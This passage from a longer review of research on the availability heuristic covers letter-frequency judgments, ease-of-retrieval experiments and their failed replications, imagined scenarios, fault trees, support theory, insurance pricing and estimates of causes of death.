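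Words did come to mind more easily by their first letter, as Tversky and Kahneman had assumed. For the average letter, about 60 percent of the words that people listed in ten seconds were first-place words. But people's frequency estimates didn't follow this pattern. In the second study, 390 students each judged a single letter. Their median estimates of the first-place share were at or below 50 percent for C, R, N and L, which are all more common in second place. For consonants that are more common in first place, people underestimated the first-place share, the opposite of a bias towards first place. If Sedlmeier and colleagues had tested only C, R, N and L, they would have found overestimates of the first-place share for every letter and might have attributed them to availability.

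Regression can't explain the English results on its own, though, because it moves an estimate towards 50 percent and never past it. In English, K is about twice as common in third place as in first, so first place accounts for about 33 percent of the two combined. By the formula, people should estimate 45 percent and still choose third place, but the median estimate in 1973 was 67 percent.

The large replication by Ebersole and colleagues gave mixed results. By their statistics for each letter, about 59 percent of people chose first place for K and 56 percent for L, but only 45 percent did for N, and people showed no clear preference between first and third place for R or V. If people went by how easily words come to mind, they should have chosen first place for all five letters. If they went by regressed frequencies, they should have chosen third place for all five, and if they went by letter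 class, they should have treated all five alike. An earlier English study by Peter White, which Sedlmeier and colleagues describe, also found that most people were right about N, R and V, but not about K and L. So ease of recall may affect judgments about some letters, but people also seem to have a fair idea of the actual frequencies.

The German studies don't settle the matter either. They compared the first position in a word with the second, and Sedlmeier and colleagues acknowledge testing only two versions of a vaguely defined idea. The studies do show that a set of exceptions is a poor basis for general claims about how people judge letters.

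### From a biased answer to the process behind it

A wrong answer in the predicted direction shows that a person did not have an accurate count or did not use it, but not what they used instead. Someone who says that K usually comes first may have thought of more words that begin with K, found them faster, or applied a rule about consonants. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to measure how easily examples come to mind, and preferably also vary it.

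In *Direct Measures of Availability and Judgments of Category Frequency*, Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff (1977) measured availability, or how easily examples come to mind. They gave 36 Hebrew-speaking students five seconds to estimate how many countries' names begin with a given Hebrew letter. For other letters, the students listed all the countries they could think of. One student begged for more time to estimate, saying, "Just wait until I can think of at least one."

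Only five country names begin with the Hebrew letter yud, but they were familiar to these students: Israel, Jordan, Japan, Greece and Yugoslavia. Twelve begin with kuf, including Cambodia, Cameroon and Qatar. The median estimates were 11.7 for yud and 7 for kuf, the reverse of the true order. The students gave the higher estimate to the letter with easier recall, typically taking 1.5 seconds to name a first country with yud and 2.9 seconds with kuf. Students who had listed all the countries they could remember gave estimates in the right order, 6.5 for yud and 10 for kuf. Searching memory thoroughly seems to have corrected much of the error.

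Yet the same experiment shows that the estimates didn't depend only on ease of recall. The students gave their highest estimate to a third letter, aleph, which does begin the most countries, although countries beginning with yud came to mind faster. They also estimated how many kibbutzim (communal settlements in Israel) begin with each of three letters. Half of them couldn't name one within five seconds, but their median estimates of 29, 23 and 10 were in the same order as the true numbers, 31, 15 and 8. Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff suspect that the students used their knowledge of which letters begin many Hebrew words. Listing examples first made the kibbutz estimates worse.

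Lewandowsky and Smith (1983), in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances on estimates of category size*, changed how easily people could recall names. Their first experiment, with 95 students in Toronto, used two lists in which 57 percent of the names were famous, all belonging to one sex. When every name appeared once, students judged that 64 percent of the names belonged to that sex. When the less famous names appeared three times each, the estimate fell to 56 percent, although students were told to count each name only once. The share of famous names among those that students recalled also fell, from 85 percent for the first list to 61 percent for the second.

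Judgment also followed recall only loosely in these results. A student who simply reported the share of famous names among those they recalled would have said 85 percent, but the average answer was 64 percent. In a later experiment, half of the names were famous, and the less famous ones appeared five times each. People recalled 43 percent of the famous names and 41 percent of the others, but they estimated that 53 percent of the names belonged to the sex with the less famous names. They may have mistaken some of the repetitions for new names.

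In the same experiment, Lewandowsky and Smith also made the less famous names easier to remember without repeating them, by showing them for longer and, in one condition, with flashing colours. This again raised both recall and the judged share of those names, though by less. Lewandowsky and Smith argue that two methods this different are unlikely to have changed recall and judgment separately, but they concede that the argument is "still correlational". Their caution is justified, because both methods give people more time to rehearse the names, and rehearsal could improve recall and separately raise the frequency estimate.

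Other researchers have also found that the link between recall and frequency estimates depends on the task. In *Availability and category-frequency estimation*, Bruce, Hockley and Craik (1991) asked people how many examples of each category had appeared in a list. Under certain conditions, people gave higher estimates for categories whose examples they recalled better, even after the researchers controlled for the true numbers. In *Availability Heuristic in Judgments of Set Size and Frequency of Occurrence*, Manis and colleagues (1993) called the evidence on category size "not fully convincing" and noted several reports that availability may play no part when people judge how often a single item occurred.

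The case for availability is fairly good when people judge the size of a group whose members they can readily recall, such as the famous names in a list, but weak when they judge how common letters are. Even the experiments on names don't show whether listeners relied on how many names they recalled or on how easy recall felt, because fame increases both.

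## The feeling of ease against the number of examples recalled

Suppose the resident thinks of six divorced couples within a minute. They might judge divorce to be common because six seems like a lot, or because the couples came to mind easily. The estimate will be high either way, so it doesn't show which reason they relied on. Most early experiments on availability, including the famous-names study, have the same ambiguity.

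*Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1991) cites the psychologist Shelley Taylor's warning that if people simply go by the examples they recall, the availability heuristic is rather trivial, because "one's judgments are always based on what comes to mind".

Schwarz and colleagues separated the two explanations by asking some people for more examples than they could comfortably think of. Someone who produces 12 examples has twice as many as someone who produces 6, but finds them much harder to recall. Recalling 12 should therefore lead to a higher judgment than recalling 6 if people go by the number of examples, and to a lower one if they go by how easy recall felt.

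### The assertiveness experiments

In the first experiment, 40 women at a German university each described 6 or 12 situations in which they had behaved assertively, or 6 or 12 in which they had behaved unassertively. They believed they were helping to develop relaxation training. Pretests had shown that most students could easily think of eight or nine such situations but found it very hard to think of more than ten. The women then rated their own assertiveness, insecurity and anxiety on 10-point scales, which the researchers combined into a single assertiveness score.

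Average self-rated assertiveness was 6.3 after 6 assertive examples and 5.2 after 12. For unassertive examples, it was 5.2 after 6 and 6.2 after 12. So women who had listed 12 unassertive examples considered themselves more assertive than women who had listed 12 assertive ones. But with only nine or ten women in each group, this crossover fell just short of statistical significance (F(1, 36) = 3.40, p = 0.07).

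The second experiment, with 158 students at a teachers' college, gave a clearer result (F(1, 142) = 6.35, p < 0.02). On a 9-point scale, the average rating was 5.2 after 6 assertive examples and 4.7 after 12, compared with 4.7 after 6 unassertive examples and 5.3 after 12.

A small check gave no evidence that students asked for 12 examples had to include feeble ones, which would have weakened the overall impression. Two judges rated the last two examples from five randomly chosen students in each condition. The last two of 12 assertive examples were about as assertive as the last two of 6, and the last two of 12 unassertive examples were more unassertive than the last two of 6.

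Another possibility is that a request for 12 examples suggests that most people can think of 12, so those who struggle feel they fall short of others. In the same experiment, Schwarz and colleagues told some students that most earlier participants had found the task easy, and told others that most had found it difficult, but this made no reliable difference. The researchers argue that it should have mattered a great deal if students were comparing themselves with others. That is reasonable, but the result also counts against their own prediction that students would pay more attention to a difficulty others didn't share.

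In the third experiment, 78 women did the recall task while listening to meditation music. Some were told that the music helps people remember behaving assertively, and others that it helps people remember feeling insecure. A woman who struggled to think of 12 assertive situations could blame the music if she believed it brought insecure memories to mind. If she believed it helped her recall assertive ones, the difficulty should have seemed even more informative about how assertive she was, because she had struggled despite the music's supposed help.

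The table shows the average self-ratings on a 9-point scale, arranged by what the women had heard about the music.

| The music is said to help recall of | 6 assertive examples | 12 assertive examples | 6 unassertive examples | 12 unassertive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive behaviour | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Insecure behaviour | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |

When women could not attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music, the earlier pattern returned. They rated themselves as more assertive after recalling 6 assertive examples (5.6) than after recalling 12 (4.5), and as less assertive after recalling 6 unassertive examples (3.1) than after recalling 12 (4.4). When they could attribute the feeling to the music, both differences reversed. The two patterns differed statistically reliably (F(1, 70) = 9.75), and Schwarz and colleagues treat this contrast as their most important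 evidence that people use the feeling of ease as information.

The evidence is weaker than it seems. Every figure in the top row is lower than the one below it, and the reversal is arithmetically the same as this difference between the rows. The results could therefore also be explained more simply. Women who expected the music to bring back confident memories may have rated themselves as less assertive whatever they recalled and however hard it was. The music also made little difference to women who had to recall 12 examples. Being able to blame it for their difficulty changed their ratings by only 0.3 or 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 and 2.0 points for women who could credit it with making 6 examples easy.

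This experiment has two further problems. Women did not find 12 examples reliably harder to recall than 6 (6.7 against 5.9 on a 9-point scale). Schwarz and colleagues also report that the earlier pattern was significant across the experiment as a whole (F(1, 70) = 4.09), but the averages in the table nearly cancel out and imply an F of about 0.1.

### How difficulty could lower a judgment

According to Schwarz and colleagues, a woman who has struggled to list 12 assertive acts reasons roughly as follows:

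1. She notices that the examples are hard to recall.
2. She attributes the difficulty to the rarity of such acts in her life, and not to a poor memory or an unreasonable request.
3. She concludes that the acts she did recall are not typical of her.
4. She therefore rates herself as less assertive than the examples alone would suggest.

She need not go through these steps in words, but the explanation requires all of them. In this task she is wrong to attribute the difficulty to rarity, since the experimenter chose the number 12 because nearly everyone finds it hard to recall that many examples.

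The same reasoning could affect estimates of risk. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes a study in which Alexander Rothman and Norbert Schwarz asked people to recall either three or eight things they did that raised their risk of heart disease. Those with no family history of the disease felt less vulnerable after recalling eight than after recalling three. When asked to recall things that lowered the risk, they felt more vulnerable after recalling eight.

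Other explanations predict the same results but give felt ease a smaller role or none. People who search for 12 assertive acts may also recall more occasions when they gave in, which could lower their self-rating. Or difficulty may make people less confident in the examples they found, so they give those examples less weight without concluding that such acts are rare. Ulrich Kühnen proposed in 2010 that the effect depends on the order of the questions. If researchers ask how hard recall was before they ask for the judgment, participants may guess that the answers should be related.

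### Combining the studies

Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 effect sizes from 263 studies in 142 papers. In conditions designed to produce the ease-of-retrieval effect, they found a medium-sized correlation of about 0.25, equivalent to roughly half a standard deviation. They also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, and estimated that this publication bias could account for up to a third of the effect.

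Weingarten and Hutchinson then estimated how much of the effect felt ease explains. Suppose that asking for 12 examples makes recall feel 2 points harder, and that among people asked for the same number, self-ratings are 0.2 points lower for each extra point of difficulty. Felt ease would then account for a drop of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points. If self-ratings fell by 1 point in total, felt ease would explain 40 percent of the effect. In the actual studies, they estimated that felt ease explained between a third and a half of the effect, and less under more cautious assumptions about measurement error and other complications.

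Even that share may overstate the effect of felt ease, because experimenters randomly assign the number of examples but not how hard each person finds the task. A woman who considers herself assertive may report that assertive examples came easily because she would expect that of herself. Her self-view would then be influencing her report of ease, and the calculated share would include an effect that felt ease did not have.

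Weingarten and Hutchinson also describe a disagreement about when the effect should occur. Some researchers expect people to rely on felt ease when they care little about a topic and don't think hard about it. Others expect people to rely on it more when they think carefully, because they are then more likely to notice how easy their thinking feels. Published experiments support each prediction. These conflicting results may mean that the effect depends on subtle conditions, but they would also be expected if researchers were finding explanations for chance results.

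The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* that chance and selective publication explain the whole literature. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so if journals mostly publish significant results, small published studies will show larger effects than large ones. A common correction is to plot each study's effect against its sampling error, fit a line and extend it to zero error. Weingarten and Hutchinson's line gave a correlation of 0.10. Because this was clearly above zero, they followed the usual advice and fitted a curve instead, which gave 0.19.

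Schimmack objects that this analysis gave tiny studies as much weight as large ones. Seven data points, each based on fewer than ten people, strongly affected the line. Six came from one unpublished dissertation on 198 children, with the results split into small groups. When Schimmack weighted each effect by its sample size, the line ended at 0.006 (95 percent confidence interval −0.040 to 0.052).

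He also assembled a new set of published studies, using only the main test from each, and again got an estimate near zero (0.020, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.088). Of 128 results, 83 percent were statistically significant, but most of those only just passed the threshold. If the effect were strong and the studies large enough to detect it, many results would be well past the threshold. From the shape of the distribution, he estimated that only about 8 percent of all the tests researchers had run, published or not, would have been significant.

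These corrections rest on assumptions. Small studies might show larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as easier topics or more careful pretesting of the number of examples, and Schimmack acknowledges that a link between sample size and effect size can have other causes. He also had to use judgment in choosing which test to count as the main one. Large new studies are a better way to settle the question because they do not need such corrections.

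### Large samples and preregistered tests

Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, tested seven well-known findings on representative samples of American adults. Six replicated, though usually with smaller effects than in student samples, but the crossover from the assertiveness experiments did not. Schimmack reports F(1, 1323) = 1.31, p = 0.25 for that test's 1,325 participants, which corresponds to an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. The same calculation gives effects of about 0.6 and 0.4 for the first two original experiments.

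In *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) tested 661 participants and also failed to replicate the assertiveness result. They had first tested whether felt ease affects how confident eyewitnesses are when they identify a suspect. In one study, 343 people gave few or many reasons for their choice. In two others, 350 and 312 people recalled few or many instances of having a strong or weak memory. Neither task affected confidence or related judgments, such as how good a view the witness had.

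In three of the four studies, Groncki and colleagues changed how difficult recall felt, yet the judgments stayed the same, so the failures did not come from a task that was too easy. In terms of the four steps above, participants noticed the difficulty but apparently drew no conclusion from it.

More recent experiments show this gap even more clearly. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 392 people in total. Participants saw unfamiliar brand logos together with pleasant and unpleasant words, recalled some of the words, and rated the brands. In the first experiment, each brand appeared with four pleasant and four unpleasant words, and participants had to recall either one or all four words of one kind. Recalling four felt harder than recalling one by a full standard deviation. People liked a brand more after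 recalling pleasant words than after recalling unpleasant ones, but whether they had recalled one word or tried to recall four made no reliable difference (F(1, 128) = 1.70, p = 0.20).

In the second experiment, each brand appeared with six words of a single kind, and participants recalled one or tried to recall all six. The difference in felt ease was larger still, at 1.61 standard deviations, but the effect on the ratings was even closer to zero (F(1, 251) = 0.02, p = 0.89).

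Ingendahl and colleagues found that people who reported easier recall gave ratings more in line with the words, even though changing felt ease had no detectable effect. Correlations of this kind support felt ease in the meta-analysis. But people who paid more attention may have both remembered the words more easily and been more influenced by them. In the second experiment, the correlation was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how well each person remembered the words.

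Tamayo, Ayala and Olivera-La Rosa (2026), in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, asked 128 psychology students to give two or six reasons why a headline might be true, or why it might be false. If students had relied on felt ease, six reasons in favour should have made a headline less credible than two, and six reasons against should have made it more credible. The results showed no sign of this pattern (p = 0.69). Students did find headlines more credible after giving reasons in favour (an average of 4.92 on a 9-point scale) than after giving reasons against (3.65).

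Tamayo and colleagues point out that even two reasons were hard to find. The median difficulty was 6.83 out of 9 for two reasons and 8.00 for six. Few students therefore experienced the easy recall that the theory requires. The researchers also suspected that the students had thought too carefully to rely on a feeling, so in a second experiment, with 135 people, they gave some participants only 20 seconds per reason. Their preprint reports no effect of the number of reasons with or without the time limit. These samples are too small to rule out a modest effect, and the headlines are a less direct test than the assertiveness task.

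Researchers still report positive results. Auger, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *On Creating Deeper Relationship Bonds*, asked people to recall few or many occasions on which a partner or friend had understood them. Those asked for many felt less understood and considered the relationship less central to who they were. But the researchers excluded 100 people, for reasons ranging from failed attention checks to inconsistent answers. Exclusions can distort a comparison if one version of the task leads to more people, or different people, being excluded.

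*I did it before, so I can do it again(?)*, a 2025 study of how recalling past successes affects expectations, found that people who had more difficulty recalling a success tended to expect less success in future, though the relation was not quite statistically significant. Everyone recalled just one example, so this is only a correlation. The same article describes an earlier experiment in which the number of examples seems to have mattered more than how easy recall felt. People who recalled five successes in dealing with a problem were more confident than people who recalled five instances of the problem, although five examples were harder to recall than one. Among people who recalled a single example, those who recalled a success were less confident than those who recalled an instance of the problem.

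### Can the effect be rescued?

One reply to the failures is that assertiveness was a poor choice of topic. Most adults have a settled view of how assertive they are, and a few minutes of difficult recall may do little to change it. Schimmack, though a critic, also makes this point and lists a few published results that look stronger than the rest. In one set of experiments, people judged how expensive a store was after recalling few or many of its cheap products. In another, people read about tourist destinations in England, recalled some of the information after a delay, and said how much they would pay for a trip. In a third, people rated their memory of an event such as New Year's Eve as worse after trying to recall many facts about it.

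In the first two sets, people had little prior knowledge to rely on, which might matter. In the third, difficulty of recall is direct evidence about the question, because someone who struggles to remember a party has a poor memory of it.

However, if settled self-views block the effect, it is hard to explain why 40 students showed such a large one in 1991. Lack of prior knowledge isn't enough to produce the effect either, because participants in the brand experiments had no opinion about the logos beforehand and still didn't show it. Ingendahl and colleagues suggest that felt ease was not very informative there because participants had seen only a limited number of words. Someone thinking of arguments for a policy has no such limit and might take difficulty as a sign that good arguments are scarce. This distinction is plausible, but it came after the results, and researchers would need to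 test it in a large study, predicting beforehand where the effect will appear.

A null result on this task is also ambiguous, because felt ease and the number of examples push the judgment in opposite directions. It could mean that neither matters much, or that both matter and cancel out. It would be a strange coincidence if they cancelled out almost exactly for assertiveness, eyewitness confidence, brands and headlines alike, but the task cannot exclude this. Researchers could learn more by changing how recall feels while keeping the number of examples the same.

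### What a failure means for the availability heuristic

The replications are evidence against the specific claim that the feeling of difficulty regularly affects judgment more than the examples a person has recalled. They do not refute the broader idea that people judge frequency by what comes to mind easily. Tversky and Kahneman wrote about the ease with which instances come to mind, but most of their results would look the same if people never noticed that ease and relied only on the examples they recalled. The resident can overestimate the divorce rate because noisy divorces are overrepresented among the couples who come to mind, whether or not recalling them feels easy.

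This again raises Taylor's worry that such a heuristic would be trivial. It would be if researchers only concluded afterwards that people had relied on whatever came to mind. But researchers can first measure which examples one group recalls and then predict the direction of another group's error, and that prediction can be wrong. It was wrong for some letters and categories, where people's estimates followed the true frequencies more closely than they followed the examples people could produce.

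## Imagined scenarios and detailed descriptions

Someone wondering whether the couple next door will divorce can think of similar couples, but this marriage has no record of past divorces to count. At the end of their 1973 paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge such events by making up scenarios, or stories that lead from the present situation to the event, and considering how plausible the stories are or how hard they were to produce. The event seems very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind, and probable if several do or if one is especially compelling.

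Tversky and Kahneman had no experiments on this, but they predicted some errors. People struggle to think through several factors that change together, so they will mostly imagine simple stories in which few things change. In a conflict, people's own plans come to mind more easily than their opponent's, so they will expect too little initiative from the other side. A compelling story can also keep other stories from coming to mind. Once the resident has pictured the neighbours quarrelling about money until one of them leaves, she will find it harder to picture them making up.

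### The simulation heuristic

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) compared imagining a scenario to running a computer model. A person sets the starting conditions and lets the story run. The more easily it reaches a particular outcome, the more strongly they judge the real situation to tend towards that outcome. People may also judge whether one event caused another by imagining that the first had not happened and seeing whether the second still follows.

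The experiments in the 1981 report are about how people imagine a different past. In one, two men share a car to the airport and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the students who read this story, 96 percent thought the second man would be more upset, although both men had expected to miss their flights and both did. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that arriving five minutes earlier is easier to imagine than arriving 30 minutes earlier.

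In another story, a Mr Jones dies when a drugged teenager drives a truck into his car. One group of students read that he had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route home. Another group read that he had left early and taken his usual route. The students then completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might. In their first answers, 33 students who had read about the unusual route changed the route and 2 changed the time he left. Among those who had read about the early departure, 8 changed the route and 16 changed the time. No one wrote that he would have survived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds sooner, although that is just as true.

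Kahneman and Tversky call a change to a story "downhill" if it removes something surprising, and "uphill" if it adds something unlikely. People prefer downhill changes. If they also imagine the future this way, a scenario will seem plausible when each step follows naturally from the one before. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people judge a scenario much more by its weakest step than by how many steps it has.

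This would make people too optimistic about plans. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 95 percent chance of success. No step looks like a serious problem, but the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Kahneman and Tversky also expected people to underestimate outcomes that come about slowly, or in many different ways that are each unlikely. They acknowledged that research on these biases was lacking. Their own experiments measured which alternatives people imagined and what feelings they expected, but not how likely people thought a future event was.

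### Imagining an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested more directly whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely. In the first experiment, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it did not affect their predictions of the team's record.

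Earlier studies found that explaining a possible event makes it seem more likely, perhaps because people think of causes for it. Carroll asked some of the students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, but this made no further difference. He concluded that the event had simply become easier to imagine. But students who picture a Carter victory may think of reasons for it without being asked, so the experiments do not rule out the older explanation. In a 1991 review, Derek Koehler proposed another explanation, that people temporarily treat an outcome as true in order to imagine or explain it, and that this affects how they interpret the evidence and what further evidence they look for.

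If ease of imagining matters in itself, an event that is hard to imagine should seem less likely after people try to imagine it. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), using an invented disease, hyposcenia-B. Some students read that it caused familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches. Others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the familiar ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the hard-to-picture ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

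The comparison with students who only read matters because headaches are more common than liver inflammation, which could by itself make one disease seem more likely than the other. A later experiment paired symptoms that were easy or hard to imagine with either AIDS or an invented disease, hyposcenia-B. Imagining the symptoms again changed how vulnerable undergraduates felt to hyposcenia-B.

Imagining an event may also affect what people do. Sherman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. This is weaker evidence about judgments of probability, since the exercise may simply have made cable television more attractive.

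In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) studied how repeatedly imagining an event affects how plausible it seems. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random into prompts for 90 events that might happen in the next five years. The students imagined a third of the events as positive, a third as negative and a third as neutral. The next day, they imagined half of the events four times and the rest once, then rated the plausibility of each on a 5-point scale. Repetition raised the average rating from 2.47 to 2.81 for positive events and from 2.27 to 2.77 for negative ones. For neutral events, the rise from 2.66 to 2.79 was not statistically reliable.

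For emotional events, students whose ratings of ease rose more also tended to show a larger rise in plausibility (r = 0.42), but the rise in plausibility correlated more strongly with emotional arousal (r = 0.59). The results for neutral events are hard to explain by ease alone, because these events became much easier to imagine (from 3.04 to 3.77 on a 5-point scale) but hardly more plausible. Emotional events also started out less plausible than neutral ones and only caught up with them, so they may have had more room to rise.

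Recent experiments on real concerns have mostly found that imagining an event does not affect how likely people think it is. *A Terrible Future* (Bø and Wolff, 2019) describes a preregistered study of 277 people, some of whom imagined hearing explosions and gunfire while sitting in a restaurant abroad. Their thoughts were more vivid than those of people who considered terrorism in general terms, but they did not see a greater risk of terrorist attacks. Their average risk rating was 2.67 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.05 among those who considered terrorism in general terms and 2.64 among those who did neither task.

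The same researchers suggested that terrorism may already be so easy to imagine that the exercise added little. They therefore tested climate-related events with 170 students in *I Can See Clearly Now* (2020), and again found that imagining a specific personal episode had no effect. They had expected flooding to be harder to imagine than extreme temperatures, but students found both equally easy, so the study could not show whether initial difficulty matters. Its main question was also a poor measure of probability, because it asked how risky it would be *if* the person experienced more floods or extreme temperatures, which is mostly about how bad these would be.

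In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) had 187 students rate how likely they were to achieve their nine most important personal goals. One group then repeatedly imagined achieving them, while other groups imagined unrelated positive events, pictured neutral scenes or searched for rotated letters. Imagining success did not make the students more confident of achieving their goals.

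In *Affect-Laden Imagery and Risk Taking* (2015), people who imagined the bad consequences of a risk felt more stress and saw the risk as greater. Some of imagination's effects on "perceived risk" may therefore come from emotion rather than a higher estimate of probability.

The older results could hold for invented diseases and similar cases, where people have little else to go on, while the newer ones concern matters that people have often thought about. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't fit Carroll's first experiment very well, because students had surely heard a great deal about Carter and Ford. None of the newer experiments repeats Carroll's or Sherman's procedure, so they limit how far the early findings apply but don't refute them.

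### Missing branches on a fault tree

The way someone describes a set of possibilities also affects which ones come to mind. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that divide the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons a car might not start, with branches for causes such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and one for "all other problems". People estimated how often the cause would fall in each branch.

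Other people received a tree with several branches missing. The missing faults still stop cars from starting, so their share should have moved to "all other problems", but most of it did not. Even car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience made this mistake. They gave a group of causes a total share of 0.44 when the tree listed them separately, but only 0.22 when it left them under "all other problems".

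Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch into two made it seem more important. But adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. So detail seems to matter mainly when it gives people more separate items to judge.

According to the availability explanation, people overlook causes that the tree does not mention. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people instead start by dividing the probability equally among the branches shown and then adjust too little. Each branch starts at about 14 percent when there are seven and at 25 percent when there are four. Removing a branch raises the starting point of all the others, and splitting one gives its causes two shares, even if people forget nothing. Fox and Clemen found similar effects when they divided a range of numbers into different intervals, where people can hardly overlook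 the rest of the range.

This is a serious alternative, especially for the mechanics, who certainly knew that ignition systems fail. Edward Hirt and John Castellan had suggested another explanation in 1988, that when a branch is missing, people may put its causes under a neighbouring one. For example, they may count a faulty starter as an electrical problem along with the battery. That would be a sensible way to read an ambiguous diagram. All three explanations can be partly right, and the original experiment can't show how much each contributes.

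### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned findings like these into a mathematical theory in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person recalls or constructs. If A and B are descriptions of two events, exactly one of which must happen, the judged probability of A is:

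P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for A and B. If the resident's support is 6 for "the couple will divorce" and 4 for "they will stay together", the judged probability of divorce is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.60.

Now suppose someone unpacks divorce into "a divorce over money, over an affair or for any other reason". The event is the same, but the parts may have support of 3, 3 and 2, which adds up to 8. The judged probability rises to 8/(8 + 4), or about 0.67. Tversky and Koehler suggest that the list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or that mentioning a possibility may make it more salient and so increase its support.

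In a revision of the theory, *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997), Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky noted that a list within one question may have less support than its parts have when people judge them separately. If A is the same event as "B or C", and B and C cannot both happen, the revised rule is:

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

In the divorce example, the list might have support of 7 instead of 8, which gives a probability of 7/11, or about 0.64. This fits the fault-tree results, where separate branches had a larger effect than added detail.

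Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58 percent. When the students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73 percent. The true figure was above 90 percent, so the more detailed question brought their estimates closer to it.

A 1995 study by Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found a similar effect in doctors. The researchers described a young woman with abdominal pain to physicians at Stanford. One group judged the probability of two diagnoses and of "none of the above", to which they gave 50 percent on average. For another group, the researchers separately listed three diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered. Those three and the remaining "none of the above" received a total of 69 percent. Equal division could explain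 part of this result too, since a longer list gives the same possibilities more shares.

The theory also predicts that the judged probabilities of A and B will add up to 1 when one of them must be true. This often holds, but Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz found exceptions in 1999. When people judged obscure matters, such as whether gasoline or alcohol has the higher freezing point, their probabilities for the two answers could add up to less than 1. People who know little about either answer may give a low probability to whichever one the question mentions.

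In a 2004 paper, Steven Sloman and colleagues compared probability estimates for a general description, such as death from "disease", with estimates for descriptions that added examples and ended in "or any other disease". Typical examples, such as heart disease and cancer, did not raise the estimate much. Unlikely examples, such as pneumonia and cirrhosis, lowered it, even though both descriptions covered every disease.

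Sloman and colleagues argue that unpacking can reduce support, contrary to the rule above, because people think of typical cases when they hear a general word, and a list of unlikely cases draws their attention away from these. If the resident hears "a divorce over a pet, over a recipe or for any other reason", support for divorce might fall from 6 to 4, and the judged probability from 0.60 to 4/(4 + 4) = 0.50. The effect of a list therefore depends on which cases it brings to mind. The reverse error occurs in the Linda problem, where added detail makes a narrower event seem more likely than the broader one that includes it.

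### Paying more for less insurance

Eric Johnson and colleagues showed in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993) that descriptions can also affect what people say they would pay. They asked people to imagine flying to London and to price a policy that would pay $100,000 if they died on the trip. People offered an average of $14.12 for a policy that covered death from terrorism, and $12.03 for one that covered death for any reason. They offered $10.31 for a third version, which covered mechanical failure unrelated to terrorism.

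The policy that covers any reason includes everything the other two cover, so it should be worth at least as much as either. The two-dollar difference in price between it and the terrorism policy might be due to chance, but the separate prices for terrorism and mechanical failure add up to $24.43, about twice the price of the broader policy. In a similar question about hospital insurance, people would pay an average of $89.10 for cover against "any disease or accident" and $41.53 for cover "for any reason".

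Support theory offers an explanation, which is that "terrorism" immediately brings a particular danger to mind and "any reason" does not. But willingness to pay doesn't reflect only perceived probability, since a person who dreads terrorism might value protection against it more highly without thinking an attack any more likely. Different people also priced the different policies, and someone who saw the terrorism policy and the broader one together would probably notice that the broader one also covers terrorism.

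## Estimates of deadly risks, and behaviour after striking events

Estimates of how many people die from each cause test judgment more directly than insurance prices do, because they can be checked against official statistics. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) made this comparison for 41 causes, ranging from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000 Americans a year.

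### Forty-one causes of death

In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, compared 106 pairs of causes of death. They said which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. They usually chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but made some striking mistakes. Asthma killed about 21 times as many people as tornadoes, yet 58 percent of the students chose tornadoes. Only 20 percent knew that strokes killed more people than all accidents combined.

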